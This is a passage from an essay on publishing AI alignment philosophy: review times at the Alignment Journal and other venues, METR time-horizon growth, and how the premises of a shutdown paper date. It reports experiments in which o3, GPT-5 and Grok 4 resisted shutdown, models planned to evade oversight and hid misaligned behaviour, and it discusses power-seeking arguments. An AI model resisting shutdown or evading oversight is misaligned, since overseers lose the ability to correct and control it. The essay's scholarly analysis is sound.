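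### Where it stood at launch

The journal opened later than its founders had hoped. Riedel had said that first submissions would come in April at the earliest. By early September 2026 the editors were inviting selected authors and planned to open to everyone in October, which they did.

On the Alignment Journal's opening day, its homepage listed four papers under review and no published papers or turnaround times. Two of the four papers apparently had no referees yet, one had one of the two it needed, and one had two of three, so three of nine places were filled. The list didn't show when the papers had arrived, so we can't tell whether recruitment was slow, but the unfilled places suggest that offering referees money doesn't fill every place at once.

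Three of the four papers rest mainly on mathematical results. The fourth, which had attracted the most referees, reviews the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including shutdown buttons. The shutdown paper's author should probably read that paper before submitting, and might consider nominating herself to review it.

The homepage advertised payment with a bonus for early reports but gave no amounts, so the $600 and $1,500 examples are still proposals. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund funded the first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the payments depend on continued donations.

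### Other ways to shorten the wait

The journal *Philosophy of AI* tries to combine speed with double-anonymous refereeing. This makes it more attractive to a little-known author than the Alignment Journal, because referees don't receive her name and she needn't advertise the paper before they read it. She should ask the editors how long a refereed decision takes on average and how many papers are still waiting for one. A journal that promises quick decisions ought to take less than the 71 days BJPS takes to reject a paper with reports.

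*ACM AI Letters*, from the Association for Computing Machinery, tries to save time by publishing short papers. A referee can read a few pages in an evening, and authors have less to revise. The whole shutdown argument would be hard to fit in a short paper, but one part of it might work, such as an explanation of why the theorem doesn't apply to agents like Thorstad's dog. The author would have to check that the short paper wouldn't stop her from publishing the full argument elsewhere.

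A special issue can save time by gathering editors and referees who already know the subject. *Philosophical Studies* has had one on AI safety. An editor of such an issue already knows what a shutdown button is and can quickly find referees who have read Thornley. Because the journal puts articles online first, a finished paper doesn't have to wait for the others. The disadvantage is that special issues have deadlines. An author who finishes a paper in January 2027 can't submit it to an issue that has already closed, and the next one might be years away.

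*Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, which dates from October 2026, gives philosophers another specialist outlet. It may spare them a few desk rejections from general journals whose editors don't care for the topic. But volumes of collected papers usually come out all at once, so a contributor who finishes early has to wait for the slowest. An author who publishes there to reach specialist readers should still post a preprint.

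An existing venue can also get faster by dropping its deadline. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) used to review papers once a year for its conference. On 29 October it began accepting them all year round, with four volumes a year. If authors finish papers on random days, they wait six months on average for an annual deadline. Year-round submission removes that wait, even if reviewing takes as long as before. The editors also hope to choose referees for their expertise, since a conference that assigns all its referees at once has to take whoever is available. However, authors no longer have a fixed decision date. The shutdown paper would suit the journal only if the author recast the argument in terms of reinforcement learning.

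### What would count as success

The founders of the Alignment Journal have promised to publish its turnaround times, its referees' workload and its authors' satisfaction. The most useful figure would be the time from submission to publication for every paper submitted in a given year, such as 2027. If the journal waits to calculate this until nearly all of those papers have a decision, the figure won't leave out slow papers the way the *Journal of Philosophy*'s 2025 averages did. The journal should also count the days authors spend revising, because readers wait through those too.

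A median of two months would be a clear success, even though it is twice the target. A median of six months would still beat many philosophy journals, but it would hardly justify the cost of paying referees. The time to the second report would be a fairer test of the payments, since it leaves out the author's revisions. If that time isn't well below the 50 days BJPS takes with unpaid referees, the speed bonus probably isn't making referees much faster.

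Even good figures on reporting times wouldn't show that the bonus made referees faster, because people may referee quickly for a new journal they want to succeed. The editors could assign the bonus at random, but they concede that they have too few users for much statistical power. Suppose they handled 40 papers a year with two referees each, and offered the bonus to half of the 80 referees. If reporting times had a standard deviation of 15 days, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 3.4 days, so an improvement of one week would barely be distinguishable from chance.

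According to Wilson (2026) in *ECR Asks*, Daniel Gorelick, the editor-in-chief of *Biology Open*, has written up a pilot of what he calls "Fast & Fair" peer review and presents it as evidence that the approach is feasible. The Alignment Journal would do well to publish a similar study after its first year, including any papers whose review went badly.

Publishing quickly is easier than refereeing well. A journal could publish every paper within a month by accepting everything, so its referees would also have to find real mistakes. Readers could check this by comparing each preprint with the published version and its review summary. If the premises are more careful and the summary includes a weakness that the author had overlooked in the preprint, the refereeing was probably worth the wait. Universities will probably take longer than readers to trust a new journal. A philosopher who needs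 a job in 2027 can't count on a hiring committee recognizing the journal, even if it accepts her paper quickly.

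## Whether an argument is still current when it is published

AI models change a great deal during a year of refereeing, but an alignment argument may hardly depend on them. A theorem about preferences, for example, stays true however long refereeing takes. The delay mainly weakens premises about current models, such as the shutdown paper's claim that some of them resist being switched off. An author can identify those premises before submitting and check them again before publication.

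### How much AI changes during a review

METR tracks AI progress with a *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

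The growth during any wait follows from the doubling time:

growth factor = 2^(days waited ÷ days per doubling)

The table applies this to a conference review that takes as long as NeurIPS's did in 2025 and to the shutdown paper's journal timetable. The last column uses the slower trend from METR (2026), which is 196 days per doubling for 2019 to 2025.

| Wait | Days | Growth at the recent rate | Growth at the older rate |
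|---|---|---|---|
| One conference review | 126 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Journal publication after two rejections | 445 | 17 | 4.8 |
| Journal publication after four rejections | 634 | 55 | 9.4 |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error of 10% would put the growth over 445 days between 13-fold and 23-fold. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

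A factor of 17 is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, as METR itself warns. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison uses reconstructed horizons, not METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain.

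METR has tested models on some tasks closer to philosophy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful. The factor of 17 is a reasonable warning that models will have changed by publication, but it doesn't measure how much they will have changed in the respects a particular paper discusses.

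### Why a more capable model may not affect the argument

The shutdown paper is about agents' preferences, while a time horizon measures their abilities. A model could progress from one-hour tasks to 17-hour tasks and still treat a shutdown instruction exactly as before. Its behaviour could also change without any gain in ability, as when Rajamanoharan and Nanda made resistance to shutdown disappear by clarifying the instructions.

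Some other premises depend more on capability. If an argument relies on the claim that no model can yet do something, more capable models will probably make that claim false. A conclusion that covers only very capable agents will apply to more real systems as models improve.

The number of new models is a better guide than growth in capability to whether the claim that current models resist shutdown is still up to date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the date METR added each model it tested. METR added GPT-5 on 6 August 2025 and four later OpenAI models by 10 April 2026, about one every two months. METR doesn't test every release, so the actual release rate may be higher.

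If each of these new models has a 10% chance of overturning a premise about how the leading models behave, the premise has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of surviving two new models (roughly one conference review). That chance falls to 48% after seven models (445 days) and 35% after ten (634 days). The 10% is invented, and one company's models resemble each other, so a premise that holds for one release is more likely to hold for the next. Still, a delay of a few months carries a much smaller risk than one of nearly two years.

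The evidence is also older than the paper. GPT-5 will have been public for 17 months when the author finishes on 4 January 2027. If she relies on the existing shutdown experiments without updating them, people who read the paper in March 2028 will be learning about models more than two and a half years old, and the journals will account for less than half of that delay.

### Sorting the premises

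An author can find the premises at risk in an afternoon:

1. Write each premise as a full sentence, and replace phrases like "current models" and "AI agents" with names or conditions.
2. Ask whether anything an AI system did could make the sentence false. If nothing could, the premise is true or false by reasoning alone.
3. If something could, ask whether the sentence covers every system with some stated property. If it does, the premise is conditional on a kind of system, and the author should explain why real systems would have that property.
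4. Treat whatever is left as model-dependent. Record the model, the version, the test and the date.

The shutdown paper turns out to have more than the two main premises its author started with.

| Premise | Sort | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that meets Thornley's conditions and prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing | Reasoning alone | A mistake in the proof |
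| Agents that people train to finish long tasks will meet those conditions and have that preference | Conditional on a kind of system | A training method that produces useful agents without the preference |
| The leading models of January 2027 resist shutdown | Model-dependent | A new model or a better experiment |
| o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 usually avoided shutdown in one test | Model-dependent, but about a past event | A mistake in the experiment |

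The claim about agents that people train connects the theorem to real AI, but it is easy to leave unstated. An author who writes "Thornley has shown that capable agents will resist shutdown" assumes this claim without defending it. Thorstad attacks the same premise with the example of his dog, which has a preference but gives way anyway.

The claims in the last two rows look alike, but only one can become false as new models come out. Later models can't change what GPT-5 did in a test in 2025, whereas "current models resist shutdown" refers to one set of models when the author writes it and another when somebody reads it. The author can avoid this problem by naming the models, though readers will then ask why they should care about those models.

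She should also remove each premise in turn and see how much of the conclusion still holds. Without the experiments, she can still argue that capable agents will tend to resist shutdown, but she has no evidence that any real system does. Without the claim about training, she can conclude only that agents of a certain kind would resist. No new model could refute that conditional claim, but it is less useful to anyone deciding how to build or supervise an AI system. If she keeps falling back on such claims, her paper will stay current because it commits her to very little.

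### The Alignment Journal's deletion test

The Alignment Journal has an editorial rule based on a similar idea. A paper's claim must still be significant after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The journal's examples of claims that pass include theorems, impossibility results and precise conceptual arguments.

Thornley's theorem will still be current after a long review, because it does not depend on any particular model. The shutdown experiments are more likely to be out of date by publication, since on Thorstad's reading most of the resistance to shutdown disappears when Grok 4 is excluded.

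The rule concerns significance, while the sorting above concerns truth, so they can give different results for the same argument. Suppose a philosopher argues that no system trained in a certain way could deceive its developers, and then one model trained that way does. The counterexample depends entirely on that model, but it refutes a general claim and would still do so after everybody had stopped using the model. The journal says it wants counterexamples to claimed guarantees, so its editors would probably accept this one.

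The rule would wrongly exclude a finding that matters because many people use the model now. If a widely used assistant resisted shutdown in ordinary work, its operators and users would need to know, even if the company planned to retire it within a year. A careful study of that assistant might be the most important alignment paper of the month, but the journal would still desk-reject it if it made no theoretical or conceptual advance.

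Careful descriptions also give later theorists material to work with. The journal rejects reports of what researchers found inside a model if they make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. But researchers have to describe several models before anyone can tell whether agents in general meet Thornley's conditions. The editors seem to see part of this problem, because their scope also includes rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems. They don't explain how such a study would pass the journal's test without a more general claim.

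Arguments about the present generation of models are a less clear case. A researcher might argue that developers can supervise today's agents by reading their written reasoning. Many models work this way, so the argument doesn't depend on any one of them and passes the rule as written. But the journal is especially interested in work that goes beyond contemporary architectures, so an editor could reasonably rank the argument low, even though it might be exactly what developers need for the next two years.

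A paper can pass the test for durability without being relevant. An argument about imaginary agents can lose nothing when every existing model disappears, because it was never about anything like them. This is presumably why the journal also asks whether some alignment researchers need to read the paper now.

### Three papers by date

Public records show how old three papers were when they were published. *Instrumental divergence* (Gallow, 2024) disputes a common argument that AI agents will seek power. Thornley's paper sets out the shutdown problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced the time horizon metric. It is a good comparison, though not a conceptual paper, because it depends so heavily on current models.

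| Paper | First public version | Published | Leading models at first | Leading models at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow | By 15 June 2023 | 6 April 2024 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and Claude 3 |
| Thornley | October 2023 | 19 June 2024 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | March 2025 | December 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |

#### Gallow on power-seeking

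Gallow wrote about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different ultimate goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. He posted a draft on the Alignment Forum to get feedback, and *Philosophical Studies* published the paper at least 296 days later.

Gallow's premises don't refer to any particular AI model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He proves that for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds some biases in what she would choose, including one against having her desires changed and one towards acts that give her more choices later, but none towards survival or gathering resources as such. He also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely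 to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

Readers of the draft, then called *Instrumental Convergence?*, found two related problems. One reader pointed out that comparing two complete plans doesn't show whether most of the best plans begin by gaining power. Suppose Sia can raise or lower a number by 1, or can improve her tools first and then raise or lower it by 10. She is equally likely to want the number as high or as low as possible. Given any two of the four results (−10, −1, 1 and 10), she is equally likely to prefer either, which agrees with Gallow's theorem, but she will always improve her tools first.

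The example works because Sia values similar outcomes similarly. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much she values one outcome from how much she values another, which other readers of the draft thought very unrealistic. The published version keeps the assumption. One reader argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to an AI's goals is to look at the training that produces AIs. If that is right, the argument depends on a premise about real systems, though it seemed to rest on reasoning alone.

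Tarsney returned to the question in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (June 2025), fourteen months after Gallow's paper came out. He concluded that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but that it may not help much with prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Growth in capability may bring real systems closer to such agents, so it bears on Tarsney's conclusion in a way it doesn't bear on Gallow's proof.

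Between Gallow's draft and Tarsney's paper, time horizons grew about thirteenfold at METR's older rate, but philosophers were still debating the same question, and they still are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a distinction close to Gallow's, between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what the agent will do. Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss (2025) announced another paper in *Philosophical Studies*, written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's argument was probably almost as current when it was published as when he drafted it ten months earlier.

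#### Thornley on shutdown

Thornley posted his paper on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in October 2023, under an earlier title, about eight months before the journal published it. Claude 3 and GPT-4o came out in between, but neither release affected his theorems. By publication, his footnote about the models of 2022 and 2023 was a little dated. Later experiments on o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 give more direct evidence about shutdown, though researchers dispute what they show.

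The premise most likely to change is the one connecting the theorems to agents that people train. Thornley is trying to change it by proposing that we train agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, which he calls incomplete preferences. Such agents would not meet the conditions that lead agents to resist shutdown. Thornley (2025) treats this as part of "constructive decision theory", which uses simple formal conditions to design and train agents. If the project works, useful agents will no longer tend to resist shutdown and the shutdown paper's conclusion will be false of them, but the theorem will still explain why the training was necessary.

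#### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on language agents

An argument that Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini published in 2023 could go out of date more easily. They argued that *language agents*, which use a language model to plan and store their goals and beliefs as ordinary text, make an AI catastrophe less likely because people can state such an agent's goals in words and read its reasoning. The argument depends on how developers build agents and on whether the text reflects what the agents are doing.

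Two years later, Goldstein co-wrote a reply to critics that cited experiments in which leading models planned to evade oversight. This evidence partly supports his earlier argument, because researchers discovered some of the misbehaviour by reading the models' written reasoning, which was legible, as he and Kirk-Giannini had hoped. It also weakens the argument, because giving a model its goal in plain language had not been enough to prevent the misbehaviour.

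#### METR's measurements

METR's paper shows that even a fast venue can publish a number that is already out of date. METR posted the paper in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading model. The NeurIPS version includes a newer model, o3, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes. But METR added GPT-5, with a horizon of about 137 minutes, to its website on 6 August, eleven weeks before NeurIPS's deadline for final versions. By the time the conference opened in December, METR had also added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

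A faster estimate has also replaced the paper's estimate that horizons double about every seven months, although the paper's abstract warned that the trend might have accelerated. The method has lasted much better than the figures. People still use time horizons, and critics like Fithian improve on them by reanalysing METR's data.

### The exchange over "AI Survival Stories"

A journal can also update an article by printing criticism and a reply. *Philosophy of AI* did this in its first volume with "AI Survival Stories", by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. The paper divides the argument that AI will destroy humanity into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems would destroy us. A "survival story" is a way that one of these premises could turn out false. Löhr, one of the journal's editors, lists four commentaries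 and a reply by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the same volume.

Rory Svarc's commentary defended the story in which people succeed in aligning AI. According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, he objected that some of their examples of badly specified rewards were several years old. He also thought their evidence that systems can learn the wrong goal was fairly theoretical. They replied with findings from the previous year that leading models had behaved in misaligned ways during tests and sometimes hidden it.

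That is a good answer to the complaint about age, but the new evidence is of a different kind. The original examples concerned training that rewarded the wrong thing, while the new ones concern what finished models did in situations that researchers had set up. Cappelen and colleagues claim little more than that the problem hasn't gone away, and the new examples show this, though not how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

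Newer models couldn't have settled Svarc's other objections. He pointed out that countries have conflicting goals without always destroying each other, and that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to exterminate anybody. Cappelen and colleagues sympathised with both points, but replied that deterrence between countries depends on roughly comparable strength, which people might not have against a superintelligent AI. To strengthen their case, they also added the assumption that an AI's desire to preserve itself is more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly replace AIs and frustrate their goals.

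Other critics got clearer concessions. Leonard Dung suggested that humanity might survive because aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones, and the authors were happy to add this as a fifth story. They also agreed with him that their method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because humanity may survive in ways nobody has listed. Kate Vredenburgh raised the possibility that people survive but live very badly, and the authors acknowledged that their definition of existential risk had left this out.

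Anyone who reads only the original article will therefore learn a four-part classification that its authors have since extended. Publishing everything in one volume helps, but people usually find articles through a search or a citation and may never see the reply. The reply also contains phrases that go out of date, such as "the newest version of Claude". A reader in December 2026 has to look up the source to find out which version that was.

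### Ways to keep the argument current

The easiest method is to put all the evidence about particular models in one dated section. In the shutdown paper, this section could be headed "Evidence from models tested before January 2027" and give the models, the wording of the shutdown instruction and the main rival explanation. The rest of the paper would rely on the theorem and on the claim about how people train agents. This takes perhaps a day of work and about a page, which is a lot of space in a nine-page position paper. The method usually fails if the author still writes "current models resist shutdown" in the abstract, because more people read the abstract than the dated section, and they will quote it without the date.

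Updating the evidence just before the final version makes it much more current at publication. On the journal timetable, if the author updates her evidence when the paper is accepted on 24 December 2027, it will be 91 days old at publication instead of at least 445, and time horizons will have grown 1.8-fold instead of 17-fold since the evidence was current. Conference authors can also make updates after acceptance. NeurIPS allowed 43 days between its 2026 decisions and the deadline for final versions.

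The check takes a day or two of reading. A language model could help search for new experiments, but since models still score philosophical arguments worse than people do, the author should decide for herself whether a result affects her premises. The check usually comes too late for her to revise her conclusion easily. If she discovers in December that all the newest models accept shutdown, she can add a sentence saying so, but if she wants to change the conclusion, the editors will probably want referees to read the paper again. This gives her a strong incentive to find that the new evidence makes no difference.

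A better time for the first check is therefore when the journal asks for major revisions. In the example, that gives her 90 days to make changes, and the referees will see them. The December check then needs to cover only a few months.

An author can keep updating a preprint after the paper is published. Thornley posted a second version of his preprint on 9 April 2024, the day after the journal accepted the paper. One of his forum posts on shutdown opens with a notice that a newer post has superseded it. The notice must have taken about a minute to write, and it is very useful to anyone who arrives from an old link. Keeping the whole text current is more work, because the author has to follow the literature for years and explain what changed in each version.

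Most authors will eventually stop updating their preprints, often without telling anybody, so a preprint last revised in 2027 may look current in 2029. A line giving the date of the last check would prevent this. The preprint and the journal article also commonly diverge, so that people quote a claim from one and cite the other. A short list of differences at the top of the preprint would help, but the author has to remember to update that too.

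An invited reply helps because somebody other than the author looks for outdated evidence. Svarc had strong reason to notice old examples, more than Cappelen and colleagues did. But an invited reply takes much more work than the other methods, because an editor has to find critics, the critics have to write commentaries, and the authors have to answer them, all for one article. Editors will do this for only a few papers, so an unknown author can't plan on it. She could send her dated section to a likely critic before the final version is due, which would catch some of the same problems.

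### Whether slowness helps

A defender of slow refereeing might say that much writing about AI responds to passing excitement. If an argument still seems important after fifteen months, it is probably about more than a single new model. On this view, a slow journal saves its readers time by filtering out papers on short-lived concerns that a fast venue would have published.

The shutdown experiments give this view some support. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's rival explanation came out in 2025, and Thorstad's doubts in 2026. An author who rushed a paper into print based on the first reports would have missed both, whereas one still waiting for referees could have taken them into account.

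But a delay filters out papers that no longer matter only if somebody reassesses them at the end of it. On the timetable for the shutdown paper, journal C's referees first judge the paper in spring 2027. They may see a revised version in the autumn, but they will mostly check whether the author dealt with their comments. Nobody has to ask in March 2028 whether the topic still matters. The paper could spend its last few months in production after a new model had made its evidence irrelevant.

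A paper also benefits more from time in public than from time in a confidential queue. Readers found problems in Gallow's draft in a forum discussion that anyone could join. If he had sent the paper only to a journal, two or three people would have read it in those months. Posting a preprint gives critics time to respond without making readers wait for the paper.

Slow review also excludes good papers whose claims soon go out of date. A warning about a model that millions of people use may be true and important for only eight months, so a journal that takes fifteen months to publish a paper will never publish it in time. An argument about randomly chosen desires would still be current years later. Authors who notice this will write more papers of the second kind, or will remove the evidence about real models from papers that needed it.

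A journal that wants to test whether arguments last could do so after publication. For example, it could publish the shutdown paper as soon as the referees are satisfied, then ask one of them a year later to add a short dated note on which premises still hold. LessWrong already does something similar by publishing posts immediately and holding a vote on them in the following year's Review.
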